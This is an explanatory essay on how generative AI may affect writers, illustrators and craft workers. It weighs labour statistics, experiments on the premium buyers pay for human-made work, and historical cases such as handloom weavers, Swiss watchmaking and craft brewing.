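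The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of jobs for writers and authors to barely change between 2025 and 2035, falling by 500 from 140,300. It expects AI to reduce demand, but thinks online media, advertising and people who read for pleasure will keep many writers in work. Its previous projections, listed in O\*NET's *New York Employment Trends*, had employment growing by 4 per cent, from 135,400 in 2024 to 140,300 in 2034. Employment had already reached that 2034 level in 2025. Because the occupation is small, the one-year rise may partly reflect changes in the survey data, but it is hard to reconcile with a collapse in writing jobs.

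Other projections are similarly flat. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects technical writers to grow by 1 per cent over the decade to 2035, and Wagedex, a website that republishes its figures, lists a 1.1 per cent fall for editors. For graphic designers, O\*NET's *Wisconsin Employment Trends* gives national growth of 2 per cent between 2024 and 2034, or about 5,600 jobs. The Bureau warns in *Employment Projections* (2026) that generative AI may limit demand for some arts, design and media jobs. These projections, like the Bureau's others, assume that technology will advance at its past pace.

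Pay has not collapsed either. In *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, Makridis (2026) compared artistic occupations more and less exposed to language models, using payroll data and household surveys that include the self-employed. He found no clear fall in earnings in the more exposed occupations. Employment results varied with the method, and some suggested slower growth. Hours responded more clearly than earnings, perhaps because people were producing more drafts for no extra pay. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but it covers only the early period after ChatGPT's release, and the exposure index leaves out image generators.

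Longer-term changes in pay differ greatly between occupations. Adobe's *Economic state of creative professions* uses official data to compare median pay over ten years, after inflation. Graphic designers' pay fell by 1.2 per cent and fine artists' by 12.1 per cent, while pay for animators and for designers of websites and apps rose by more than 17 per cent. Most of that decade came before generative AI, so these changes are weak evidence of its effects, and something other than AI was pushing down fine artists' pay.

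British job adverts are more encouraging. *Demand for Creativity and AI Skills in the Post-ChatGPT Labour Market* (Wang, Baksy and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Creative PEC's findings, found that employers asked for creativity more often after ChatGPT's release. The link between demand for creativity and demand for AI skills strengthened most in highly skilled jobs in places where creative firms cluster. Senior designers in London may therefore be doing better than copywriters in small towns.

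### Routine commissions and distinctive work

The evidence suggests that routine work has suffered most. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites research by Teutloff and colleagues finding that demand for writing and translation fell most sharply for short-term jobs. On Upwork, postings for blog posts and similar content have fallen much faster than those for graphic design. On the stock-image site, the sellers who left seem to have been weaker, and those who stayed moved away from the kinds of images AI users were making.

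Two findings appear to contradict this. Upwork's most successful freelancers were no safer than others, and on Pixiv the most productive 1 per cent of illustrators cut their uploads disproportionately. But neither group was necessarily doing distinctive work. A freelancer can earn a "Top Rated" badge by delivering hundreds of competent product descriptions on time. Kim and colleagues measured productivity by the number of uploads, and an illustrator who posts a new Pokémon picture every day is competing with AI on volume, where it is strongest. These results suggest that reliability and speed no longer protect people, but they don't show whether a recognisable style does.

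None of the studies measured whether clients could recognise an artist's work. That would be the best test, because an editor who wants a particular illustrator's drawings has no reason to accept someone else's, while an editor who just needs a picture of a handshake has many alternatives.

In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 verified professional visual artists. Respondents reported that generative AI had overwhelmingly negative effects, including fewer job opportunities and more stress. Most strongly opposed using it, and some described pressure to do so from clients, bosses and colleagues. Verification kept hobbyists out but didn't make the sample representative, since artists who are angry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. The results are therefore better evidence of what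 artists are experiencing than of how many have lost work.

Freelancers in Bangladesh, a poorer country, have responded very differently. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 of them. Ten of the 11 who worked in design and media used AI. Seven of the 11, including six who used AI, said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers. The sample is far too small to measure job losses, but it shows that using AI does not remove the fear of being replaced by it. People who depend on clients abroad may also feel less able to refuse a tool that their competitors use.

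### Whether demand grows as fast as the work shrinks

One of the Bangladeshi designers, Mostafizur Rahman, said that a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes. Compared with four eight-hour days, that is 128 times faster, so designers would have to sell 128 times as many logos to work the same hours. The real reduction is smaller, because someone still has to talk to the client and make changes. Even if each logo took a full day, designers would have to sell four times as many.

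Software has faced much less pressure from automation, and Bessen estimates that its total output is still growing faster than output per developer. Companies can also keep adding features to a program for years, whereas a café needs only one logo and will not buy more because the price falls.

Demand for images has nonetheless grown. On the stock-image site, production without AI fell to 85 per cent of its former level, while AI images added about 151 per cent of that level. If an AI image took more than about a tenth as long to make as an ordinary one, people spent more time making images than before (0.85 + 1.51 × 0.1 ≈ 1.00). Much of that time would have been unpaid, because most images on the site never sell. The extra demand did not help those who kept working without AI, whose sales fell by more than a quarter.

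Much of the growth in text may never reach a market. Chin and colleagues found that content writing accounted for 14.5 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled but only 1.3 per cent of Upwork postings. A shop owner who once paid for 20 product descriptions can now produce 200 without hiring anyone. There may be far more advertising copy than in 2022, but copywriters earn nothing from copy that customers produce themselves.

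## Whether buyers pay more for things made by people

The human-made premium is the extra amount buyers pay for an item because a person made it. Researchers have looked for it in mugs, prints, stories and songs. People usually rate a picture or story lower when they think AI made it, but they don't reliably pay less for it. This difference matters because makers' income depends on what customers pay, and most of the published experiments measured only opinions.

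### Handmade gifts

The best-known evidence on ordinary goods is *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015), which compared products described as handmade with products described as machine-made. In four studies, the handmade description made products more attractive, mainly because people felt that handmade things symbolically "contain love". This explanation held after the researchers accounted for the maker's effort and pride and for the product's quality, uniqueness and authenticity.

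The effect depended on what the product was for. According to Fuchs and colleagues, people were keener to buy handmade than machine-made gifts for loved ones, but not for people they were less close to. They also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to express love than when they wanted the product that worked best. A potter may therefore do better selling wedding presents than everyday replacement bowls.

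*Consumers value handmade products* (2015), a press summary from the American Marketing Association, reports that customers valued handmade products even when they did not know who made them. This is good news for craft workers who sell through shops, since their customers never meet them.

Factories can benefit from this too. According to the same summary, few products are purely handmade or purely machine-made, so managers have much freedom in how they describe them. A company could mould its mugs by machine, have someone paint the handles, and advertise the hand-painting. It would then collect part of the premium while employing very few potters.

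*Made with Love*, a later study from QUT in Australia, found the effect in only some buyers. In its experiment, people imagined buying a gift for a loved one and saw a photo of the same mug. One group read that it was handmade, another that it was machine-made, and a third read nothing about how it was made. People thought the handmade mug contained more love and said they would pay more for it, but only if they scored low on "locomotion", a psychologist's term for the urge to get on and do things. Nobody had to buy the mug, so the experiment is weak evidence even for the people who said they would pay more.

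### What people say about art by AI

For art, researchers can show people the same picture and change only the label. Columbia Business School summarises experiments by C. Blaine Horton Jr., Michael White and Sheena Iyengar, which involved nearly 3,000 people. Fourteen of the pictures were less famous works by human artists, including Warhol and Gauguin, and the other 14 were AI images in similar styles. People generally could not tell which were which. The researchers then labelled the images as human-made or AI-made regardless of their actual origin.

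In one exercise, people valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent lower than art labelled as human-made. They estimated what the art was worth but did not have to buy any, so the figure does not measure lost sales.

The label had less effect on how the pictures looked to people. When each person saw only one kind of label, the label hardly changed their ratings of colour and complexity, but people still thought the AI-labelled pictures were cheaper and took less skill. A human label made a picture seem more creative only if the viewer had just seen a picture labelled as AI-made, rather than other human work.

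Horton and colleagues' results therefore seem to show that buyers pay less for AI work, rather than more for human work. If that is right, an illustrator gains more from rules that make her competitors disclose their use of AI than from labelling her own work. MIT Sloan reports that Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline found nearly the opposite: people favoured content they knew was made by humans but had no aversion to AI content. If their finding holds, she would need to advertise that she drew the picture herself. It is unclear which result is right, and the answer may depend on what people have to compare the work with.

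The way researchers ask the question affects the answer. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) describes one experiment in which 250 people rated art on a scale and another in which 102 people chose between two works. The preference for human art appeared in the choices but not reliably in the ratings. Choosing between works is more like shopping than rating them is, but shoppers also see prices, and they might buy a cheaper AI print even if most would rather have the human one.

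Other opinion studies mostly agree that people prefer human work, but they disagree on why. ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) reports that people valued human-made art more highly than AI art, even though both produced similar emotional responses. Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed* describes five studies of pictures and poems in which people felt less awe and empathy when they believed AI had made the work.

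In *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey about effort and imperfection in creative work, 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made work than for AI work. However, they didn't have to spend any money to say so, and it may have felt like the decent answer.

### When people have to pay

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether people act as they say they would. They recruited 654 Americans online and gave them the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half the readers were led to believe Brown had written it, and the other half knew it was by AI. The story stopped halfway, and readers had to decide what they would give up to read the ending.

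Readers could offer part of a 50-cent bonus for the ending, and separately up to six minutes of typing. The researchers then drew a price at random. A reader who offered 20 cents would get the ending for 12 cents if that was the price drawn, but would not get it if the price was 30 cents. Her offer determined only whether she bought the ending, not the price, so she had no reason to offer less than it was worth to her.

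Readers who thought the story was by AI rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower on an overall index of quality. They found it less authentic and more predictable, for instance. But their offers differed by 0.2 cents, or about 1 per cent, and the time they would spend typing by less than 2 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant. Among the 36.6 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but made almost no difference to what they offered.

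This is good evidence that opinions can exaggerate the premium, but it does not show that the premium is zero. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more. At that rate, a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in the rating would reduce offers by about 1.3 cents, probably too little for a study of this size to detect. Readers also made their offers after starting the story, when they may have wanted to know how it ended regardless of who wrote it. A shopper choosing between two unopened novels might care more about the author. And the offers were private, whereas some people buy human-made things partly so that others will notice.

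Auctions of pictures have given similar results. In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) planned 12 laboratory sessions of 20 people, each of whom would bid in ten auctions. They selected human and AI images that people could not tell apart, so that any difference in bids between informed groups would come from knowing whether a person or AI had made the picture. They state the result in the title of their 2025 paper, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*.

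That study could have missed a fairly large premium. The average bids of people who knew the origin had a standard deviation of £2.33. With 60 people in each group, as planned, the study could reliably detect only differences of about £1.20 or more (2.8 × 2.33 × √(2/60) ≈ 1.19), and perhaps not even those if people in the same session behaved alike. It would often have missed a premium of 80p on a small print, which would matter a great deal to an artist.

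The researchers, joined by Timo Heinrich, have since run a larger version with members of the British public. The plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), called for about 250 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 58p. Each person gets £12 to bid for prints or for mugs with a haiku on them. The highest of four bidders wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. The researchers predicted that people would bid less for AI work. TUHH's *A Silver Lining?* (2026) announced the resulting paper in July.

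The mugs are a poor test of demand for craft, whatever the result. They are printed with haikus, and the human-written haikus come from an archive of old books. Someone who pays extra for one is paying for the work of a poet who is probably long dead, and no potter is involved.

In another auction, people bid more for AI landscapes than for human-made ones. For *The Creativity of AI*, Prisse (2026) commissioned charcoal drawings of animals, simple commercial logos and watercolour landscapes, then had the image generator Stable Diffusion make new versions of them. People consistently rated the AI versions as more creative. They liked the detail, colours and composition, and mistakes did not put them off. Prisse concludes that people preferred the AI pictures because they looked better. Artists who rely on a premium for human-made work therefore need it to be large enough to make up for any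 difference in looks.

### One copy or five hundred

The strongest evidence that buyers actually pay more for things made by people comes from Imas. On Patel's podcast, he described an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they valued a print by a person much more highly than one by AI.

Imas thinks exclusivity is a large part of the reason. In earlier experiments with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that others, chosen at random, could not have it. They seem to have liked having something that others could not get. The buyers were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off, and because the exclusion was random, it did not suggest that the product was especially good.

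Imas and Mandel tested whether AI weakens this effect. According to Imas's essay, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and that of an AI print by 21 per cent. These percentages compare one copy with many, so they are not the premium for human work, but they do affect it. Suppose a human-made print sells for £10 and an AI print for £8 when there are many copies. As single copies, they would sell for £14.40 and £9.68, and the premium for the human-made print would grow from £2 to £4.72.

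On the podcast, Imas said instead that the price of the human-made print fell a lot when there were 500 copies, but that for the AI print there was "no difference". If so, the single AI print in the example would still sell for £8, and the gap would be £6.40. The two accounts can't both be exactly right if they describe the same experiment. Imas may have been speaking loosely, or the 21 per cent may have been too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The essay's figures are more specific, so they are probably safer to use. In both accounts, exclusivity adds much more to human work than to AI work.

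This might also explain why Lane and colleagues found no premium. Their participants bid on small prints that anyone with the image file could reproduce, so each print was closer to one of 500 copies than to a unique work. If so, the premium should be larger for a commissioned table than for a print from a museum shop. A mug from a potter who makes four hundred of the same design would fall somewhere in between, because each mug is slightly different but none is rare.

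An artist can still earn far more by selling many copies instead of one. If 500 copies of the print sold for £10 each, she would earn £5,000 before costs, compared with £14.40 for a single exclusive copy.

### Most buyers cannot tell by looking

In 1899, the economist Thorstein Veblen compared a silversmith's handmade spoon with a machine-made one of cheaper metal. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* recounts his argument that even if the two looked the same, people would value the handmade spoon more, but only if they knew which was which.

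People buying a picture usually don't know whether a person made it. In a test before the laboratory auctions, people estimated the chance that each image was by a person, and they were wrong by 43.5 percentage points on average. Answering 50 per cent every time would have been wrong by 50 points, so looking at the pictures helped very little. The images dated from 2024 or earlier, and image generators have improved since.

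People can also be wrong about who made the pictures they like best. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses an online test in which 11,123 people made 542,208 judgements about whether pictures were by a person or by AI. The test used 24 well-regarded human works, some from the fifteenth century, and 26 AI images. The two pictures people most often named as their favourite were both by AI. Even the people with the lowest opinion of AI art chose AI pictures as their favourites, and people tended to believe their favourite was human-made.

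This may be because believing a person made a picture makes people enjoy it more, or because people assume that no machine could have made a picture they love. The second explanation would be bad for human artists, because AI pictures that were good enough would also get the premium.

In *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) played songs by people or by AI to 1,248 regular listeners to pop and electronic dance music, who generally could not tell the difference. Listeners who did not know the origin slightly preferred the AI songs and were willing to pay as much for them as for human ones. When told that AI had composed a song, listeners liked it less and were willing to pay less for it. This is one of the clearer signs that disclosure can affect what people would spend, at least on entertainment.

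However, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They’re Told It’s AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports that the effect came mainly from pop listeners. In an earlier experiment with electronic dance music, disclosure did not lower ratings. Perhaps pop fans feel more connected to the singer, while dance music listeners care mostly about the beat.

A handmade object shows more signs of how it was made than a digital file does. A hand-thrown bowl may have ridges from the potter's fingers, and a customer at the workshop can watch the potter make it. But a bowl cast from a mould of a hand-thrown one would have the same ridges, so a shopper who sees only a photo online has to trust the description.

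### Labels for human work

Sellers and governments are trying to use labels to tell buyers how a work was made. The American Authors Guild has launched a "Human Authored" label for books, according to NIM's *Consumer response to AI-generated books in a pressured market*. Amazon has guidelines on when authors must disclose their use of AI, and the EU's AI Act introduces compulsory labels for some AI content. In March 2026, Hachette withdrew a horror novel because of concerns that it was partly written with AI.

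Disclosure rules leave large gaps. Friedrichsen and colleagues point out that under the AI Act a musician can use AI to write the lyrics or the backing track without labelling the song, as long as a person has final oversight of the whole process. Listeners who want to avoid AI music might buy it without knowing. If a stricter rule required a label on every song that involved any AI, so many songs would carry the label that listeners would learn very little from it.

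Mixed work complicates pricing as well as the rules. When Horton and colleagues told people that an artist and AI had made a picture together, they valued it less than human work but more than AI work. A designer who uses AI only for rough sketches would lose part of the premium if she admitted it. She might keep the full premium by saying nothing, so a disclosure rule tends to punish honest sellers if nobody can check compliance.

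Certificates for human work have a similar weakness. A certifier who sees only a finished manuscript has little evidence of how it was written, and the larger the premium, the more an author gains by lying. Horton suggested letting customers see the work happen, for example by having an artist paint in a museum lobby and then selling the painting. This is convincing but slow, and it suits potters and portrait painters much better than novelists.

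There is very little evidence that labels change what people buy. Abel and Johnson noted in January 2025 that online retailers had started to require labels for AI books, but that nobody had yet studied the effect on sales. Most experiments showed people the label directly and told them to consider the work, whereas shoppers may not notice a small badge on a crowded page, or may not believe it.

The stock-image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied is the closest thing to a test in a real market. It required sellers to label AI images, but sales of images made without AI still fell by 28 per cent. The labels may have kept the loss from being larger. Stanford GSB reports that Goldberg and Lam saw the two kinds of image as substitutes. Stock images are unlikely to show a premium for human work, though, because buyers have little reason to care who made them.

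Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'* that AI products are flooding online marketplaces, but customers are choosing human-made ones. That is encouraging for people who sell there, but buyers may be rejecting AI products for their poor quality as much as out of loyalty to human makers. If so, human makers' advantage will shrink as AI products improve.

Some collectors pay well for art that they know involves AI. Christie's raised more than $700,000 from a sale of AI art in early 2025, beating its estimates, according to Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*. More than 6,000 artists protested. The auction house argued that the works showed "human agency", so even this sale relied partly on the appeal of the people behind the art. A novelty sale with famous backing is also weak evidence of what ordinary buyers will pay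 for AI prints once they are widespread.

In some markets, customers cannot pay more for human work even if they want to. Streaming accounted for 69 per cent of recorded music revenue in 2024. A subscriber normally pays the same fee whatever she plays, and the services divide the money according to each artist's share of streams. She can support human musicians only by playing them more often. A million AI songs with one stream each would take as much of that money as one human hit with a million streams. Labels identifying AI songs could help human musicians by changing what people listen to, but only if listeners check them.

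### Why a premium does not mean more work

Sales of handmade goods can fall even when buyers are willing to pay a large premium for them. Suppose a factory bowl costs £18, a potter's bowl costs £35, and a customer will pay up to £20 extra for a handmade one. The potter's bowl costs £17 more, so the customer buys it. Then automation cuts the price of the factory bowl to £8. The potter's costs haven't changed, so she still charges £35. Her bowl now costs £27 more than the factory one, and the customer buys the factory bowl, although an experiment would still find that the customer would pay £20 extra for a handmade one.

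The potter can keep this customer at the same price only if the premium the customer will pay grows to at least £27. Imas expects premiums to grow as people get richer, but none of these experiments tested that. Giving someone a 50-cent bonus or £12 to bid with cannot show how they would spend a much larger income. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same households as their incomes rose, or compare richer and poorer buyers of the same goods, and record whether they bought the handmade version.

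The number of buyers willing to pay extra matters as well as the average premium. If 5 customers in 100 would pay £40 extra for a handmade bowl and the rest nothing extra, the average premium is only £2, which an experiment might easily miss. A potter could still make a living from such customers if she could reach enough of them, and the internet has made that easier. But they would not support a large increase in the number of potters.

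Spending on one handmade item can also replace spending on another. People buy gifts for a limited number of occasions, so someone who gives her sister a handmade bowl for her birthday may be buying it instead of a handmade scarf. The experiments that found people willing to pay more for a gift did not measure how many gifts they bought over a year.

Even if total demand rose, existing makers might not benefit much. If illustrators who had lost work to AI took up pottery because handmade bowls sold at a premium, they would compete with existing potters for the same customers. More people would then have some work as potters, but each might sell fewer bowls or have to charge less for them.

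## What happened to handmade goods when factories took over

History is a better guide to what people buy after decades of rising incomes, because experiments that give people a few pounds to bid with cannot reproduce that rise. Factories have been lowering the price of cloth, furniture and crockery for more than two centuries, and people in industrial countries have become many times richer. If wealth creates demand for handmade goods, some of the crafts that factories displaced should have recovered by now.

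### Why handloom weavers prospered first

Britain's cotton weavers benefited from machines at first, though they later lost work to them. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, spinning machines had cut this to 300 hours, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Almost all weaving was still done on handlooms, so the cheap yarn created a great deal of work for weavers. In the best years, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

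Power looms, which wove cloth by machine in factories, spread slowly at first and then very quickly in the 1820s. Pay in the table is in old pence, 240 to the pound.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Weekly pay | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | | |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240d | Very few |
| 1813 | 212,000 | | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99d | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | About 250,000 | 75d | 100,000 |

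The number of handloom weavers kept rising while their pay collapsed, so employment figures alone would have made the trade look as if it was thriving in 1820. By one parliamentary measure, a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds in the early 1820s. Some weavers may have stayed because they valued their independence, but Acemoglu and Johnson think most had few other jobs to go to.

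The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, cannot explain the early part of that fall. Average pay across the cotton industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815, although factory workers' pay held steady, so handloom weavers must already have been earning much less. There were hardly any power looms then, and the early ones worked little faster than a handloom. Another likely cause is the growing number of weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and the boom had attracted thousands of newcomers, including spinners who had lost their work to machines. Pay in a craft can fall even before a machine competes with it if people displaced from other work take it up.

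The number of handloom weavers collapsed later. About 40,000 remained in the cotton industry in 1850, and only about 3,000 in the early 1860s. Hand weaving has never returned to anything near its old scale. Weavers in Scotland's Outer Hebrides still make Harris Tweed at home on treadle looms, using yarn from mills, but there are at most a few hundred of them.

The weavers' experience suggests that cheap factory goods help makers who use them as materials and hurt those who compete with them. Cheaper factory yarn lowered the price of handwoven cloth and gave weavers more work, but factory cloth later competed with what they made. People at the time drew too general a lesson from the first stage. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour, but he had changed his mind by 1821.

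### Handmade goods for the few who could afford them

According to Bessen, an American weaver minding seven or eight power looms in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth per hour as a handloom weaver making comparable cloth in 1802. To earn the same hourly pay, a hand weaver in 1902 would have had to charge over 25 times as much for the labour in each yard. Some buyers might have paid that, but very few could have afforded to clothe a family at that price.

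The Arts and Crafts movement began in Britain in the second half of the nineteenth century. Its members disliked both the look of factory goods and what factory work did to the people who made them. But their best-known figure, the designer and socialist William Morris, sold his hand-printed wallpaper, handwoven textiles and hand-knotted carpets mostly to wealthy customers. He reportedly complained that he spent his life "ministering to the swinish luxury of the rich". In 1896 his private press published 425 paper copies of an edition of Chaucer at £20 each, over two months' pay for a skilled worker.

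The architect C. R. Ashbee tried to build a community of makers. He founded the Guild of Handicraft in east London in 1888, and in 1902 he moved its craftsmen, about 50 of them, and their families to the Cotswold town of Chipping Campden. They made silver, jewellery and furniture, but the business failed within about six years of the move.

Competition added to the trouble caused by high prices. The London department store Liberty sold silver in a similar style that its suppliers made largely by machine, and many customers were happy with it, evidently because they wanted the look more than the handwork. Ashbee also complained about amateurs with private incomes, who could sell their work for less than it would cost a professional to make. Today's potters compete with both machine-made goods and amateurs of this kind.

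In the United States, the furniture maker Gustav Stickley used machines for much of the cutting and shaping and sold to a broader middle-class market. His company went bankrupt in 1915, after it had expanded too far and fashions had changed. The Arts and Crafts movement had a lasting influence on design and how art schools taught, but it did not restore hand production as a large source of jobs.

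### How Swiss watches survived quartz

The Swiss watch industry is the best-known example of an old technology recovering. A mechanical watch runs on a spring and gears, while a quartz watch keeps time by the vibration of a crystal and is far more accurate. The Japanese company Seiko released the first quartz wristwatch in 1969 at $1,250, about the price of a small car. Works in Progress' *Watch men* (2025) reports that within a decade Seiko was selling quartz watches for 2 or 3 per cent of that price. More than half of Switzerland's watch companies collapsed.

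Quartz was only one of the causes. The historian Donze traces the growth of Japan's watch industry to the mass production of good mechanical watches in the second half of the 1960s, before quartz watches were cheap. Favourable exchange rates also helped Japanese exporters in the 1970s.

The earliest figures in the table come from Works in Progress. Output for 2008 comes from Raffaelli's *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field* (2013). The 2025 figures come from the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in 2025* and Swissinfo's *Swiss watch industry records first job decline since Covid*.

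| Year | Swiss watches (millions) | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | | 89,000 |
| 1974 | 96 | |
| 1983 | 45 | |
| 1985 | 60 | 33,000 |
| 2008 | 26.1 | |
| 2025 | 14.6 (exports only) | 64,807 |

If the job counts are comparable, the Swiss watch industry has taken 40 years to regain about 57 per cent of the jobs it lost, and it still employs about a quarter fewer people than in 1970. Revenue recovered much more fully. Raffaelli found that Switzerland's share of world watch exports by value fell from 55 per cent to about 30 per cent, then returned to 55 per cent by 2008.

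Jobs in the watch industry came back even though production did not. The industry made roughly 1,100 watches a year per job in the early 1970s and now makes about 225. This is partly because mechanical watches take more work to make than quartz ones, but today's workforce also includes designers, managers and office staff, and high prices can cover their salaries.

#### Whether the watches are handmade

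Blancpain followed one of two very different strategies that contributed to the recovery. In 1981 Jean-Claude Biver, a former Omega executive, and Jacques Piguet, who came from a watchmaking family, bought the dormant watch brand for 22,000 Swiss francs. They advertised its watches as handmade and promised never to sell a quartz one. Sales rose from nearly 9 million francs in 1985 to 56 million in 1991, which was still small compared with those of the established luxury brands.

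The consultant Nicolas Hayek merged the two largest Swiss watch groups and moved production into a few automated plants. Their cheap quartz watch, the Swatch, had 51 parts instead of the usual 91, and machines could insert all of them. Total Swiss watch output rose by a third between 1983 and 1985, but employment in 1985 was little more than a third of its 1970 level. Even prestigious brands in Hayek's group had to take their movements, the working parts inside the case, from the shared plants.

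A mechanical watch isn't necessarily handmade. Swiss watchmakers used specialised machines long before quartz watches appeared, and today computer-controlled machines may cut parts for a mechanical watch before people assemble and adjust them. Families in the Jura mountains once made watches at home, but an earlier industry census reported by Swissinfo found only about a hundred people still doing so. The same census implies that about 41,000 people worked in production. Production jobs include both skilled handwork and running machines.

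#### What the buyers were paying for

By 2008, Swiss mechanical watches had an average export price of $2,612, compared with $211 for Swiss quartz watches. Quartz watches kept better time, so buyers of mechanical watches were clearly paying for something other than function. Mechanical watches made up 16.5 per cent of Swiss watch exports by number but more than 70 per cent by value.

To find out how the companies achieved this, Raffaelli analysed 700 advertisements for Swiss watches from trade journals between 1970 and 2008. Over that period, the companies went from selling accuracy to selling history and prestige. Only 8 per cent of the advertisements from 1984 described the watch as mechanical, compared with 78 per cent in 2006. The share that mentioned when the company was founded rose from about 5 per cent before 1983 to 28 per cent from 1990 on, and references to Switzerland also became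 more common.

The advertisements are evidence of what sellers thought would work, but they don't show whether buyers valued human work or status. A buyer can enjoy owning a watch from an old Geneva firm without caring whether a person or a machine cut its gears. The MoonSwatch, a £240 quartz watch from 2022, had a plastic-based case and copied the design of an Omega that cost over £7,000 more. Some people queued for more than two days to buy one. They wanted the design and the name, and perhaps to own something scarce, but they can't have been paying for a watchmaker's handwork.

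*Swiss Watch Industry 2026* (Faurote, 2026) reports that Switzerland exported 43 per cent fewer watches in 2025 than in 2016, while their total value rose by 34 per cent and their average price by 133 per cent. *High-end boom masks Swiss watch industry polarisation* (Swithinbank, 2026) attributes three-quarters of the industry's growth to ultra-luxury watches. One would expect this pattern if exclusivity mainly raised prices, and it is not reassuring for watchmakers at ordinary firms.

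Some of the recent trouble is probably temporary. Employment fell by 1.3 per cent in the year to September 2025, which the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry links to a weaker market amid American tariffs, falling Chinese demand, expensive gold and a strong franc. Exports in the first nine months of 2026 were up 2.7 per cent, according to IDEX Online's *US Surge Drives 11.7% Rise in Swiss Watch Exports*. But Bilanz's *Uhrenindustrie in der Krise* (2026) reports short-time working and threatened jobs while demand for luxury watches is growing. Zenith and Breitling are among the brands in difficulty, so a well-known name doesn't guarantee a share of that demand.

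### Beer, records and portraits

American brewing had a more complete revival, at least by number of businesses. The country had over 4,000 breweries in the 1870s. Competition from larger breweries cut this to about 1,500 by 1910, and Prohibition closed most of the rest in the 1920s. Several hundred opened or reopened after Prohibition ended in 1933, but decades of mergers and competition from national brands reduced the number to fewer than 100 by the late 1970s. Small craft breweries then began to open, and by the early 2020s there were more than 9,000.

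Craft breweries make about an eighth of American beer but take in about a quarter of what drinkers spend on it, so a pint of craft beer costs roughly twice as much as other beer. Employment at breweries more than doubled between 2008 and 2016, but many of the new workers serve customers in taprooms, which is closer to waiting tables than to brewing. Growth has since stalled, and in 2024 more craft breweries closed than opened.

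Most craft beer is made on a small scale rather than by hand. Brewers use steel tanks, pumps and canning lines, much as large companies do. Drinkers mainly gained flavour and choice, after years in which the big brands sold very similar lagers. Some surely also like knowing the brewer. But the Chicago craft brewer Goose Island still sold widely after the multinational brewer Anheuser-Busch bought it in 2011, so local ownership cannot have mattered to all its customers.

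Imas expects craft brewing to last, but Trammell draws nearly the opposite lesson from beer. He argues that people may pay a little extra for ale actually brewed by Trappist monks, but that newer beers have still taken sales from older ones. Craft beer shows that a large market can divide into many small ones, which helps new makers but leaves each of them exposed to the next new product.

The return of vinyl records is evidence that people can become attached to an old format, but it is almost no evidence of demand for handwork, because machines press the records now as they did in the 1970s. The return is also only partial. Americans buy more than 40 million records a year, even though almost any song is available online, compared with over 300 million a year at the peak in the 1970s.

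Photography took most of the market for small painted portraits. It also made portraits affordable to many more people, so demand for portraits grew enormously, though demand for painted ones did not. Most of the work this created was in a new occupation, and Britain's census recorded 51 photographers in 1851 and 2,879 in 1861. Some miniature painters became photographers or coloured photographs by hand. Painters of large portraits kept some wealthy and institutional customers, but there are no good counts of how many made a living from painting them.

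### The crafts nobody celebrates

Swiss watches and craft beer are famous because they recovered. In the early nineteenth century, tens of thousands of men, women and children in the English Black Country made nails by hand. Machines took over the trade, and no luxury nail industry replaced it. Few people study why, since nobody expected hand nailmaking to revive.

Writers who ask whether watchmaking can survive new technology usually start with the Swiss, which introduces a similar bias. London, Paris and Amsterdam also had flourishing watch workshops in the eighteenth century, but none of them became the watchmaking center that Switzerland is today.

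The Swiss also had help that most hand trades lacked. By the early 1980s the two main watch groups employed over half of the industry's remaining workers and were technically insolvent. A consortium of banks kept them running with emergency credit while Hayek reorganised them, so brands, tools and trained workers were still there when richer buyers became interested in mechanical watches. Nobody did the same for the handloom weavers, who worked separately at home and owned no brand that customers would recognise.

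A few well-known cases can show how a hand trade revives, but not how often this happens. A fair test would follow every hand trade in an old census, such as Britain's in 1851, to the present. If 3 trades in 100 had recovered, a reader who knew only those 3 would be far too optimistic. Well-known cases can also make a reader too pessimistic. Historians write about the handloom weavers, for example, because their fall was so steep.

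### Were the buyers too poor, or did they want other things?

Imas thinks artisans declined because their customers were too poor to turn down cheaper goods, and that richer customers will choose differently. The Arts and Crafts movement fits this account well, because rich people bought Morris's carpets and others could not afford them. Swiss mechanical watches also fit, because they returned as luxuries in a much richer world after better and cheaper alternatives had made them unnecessary.

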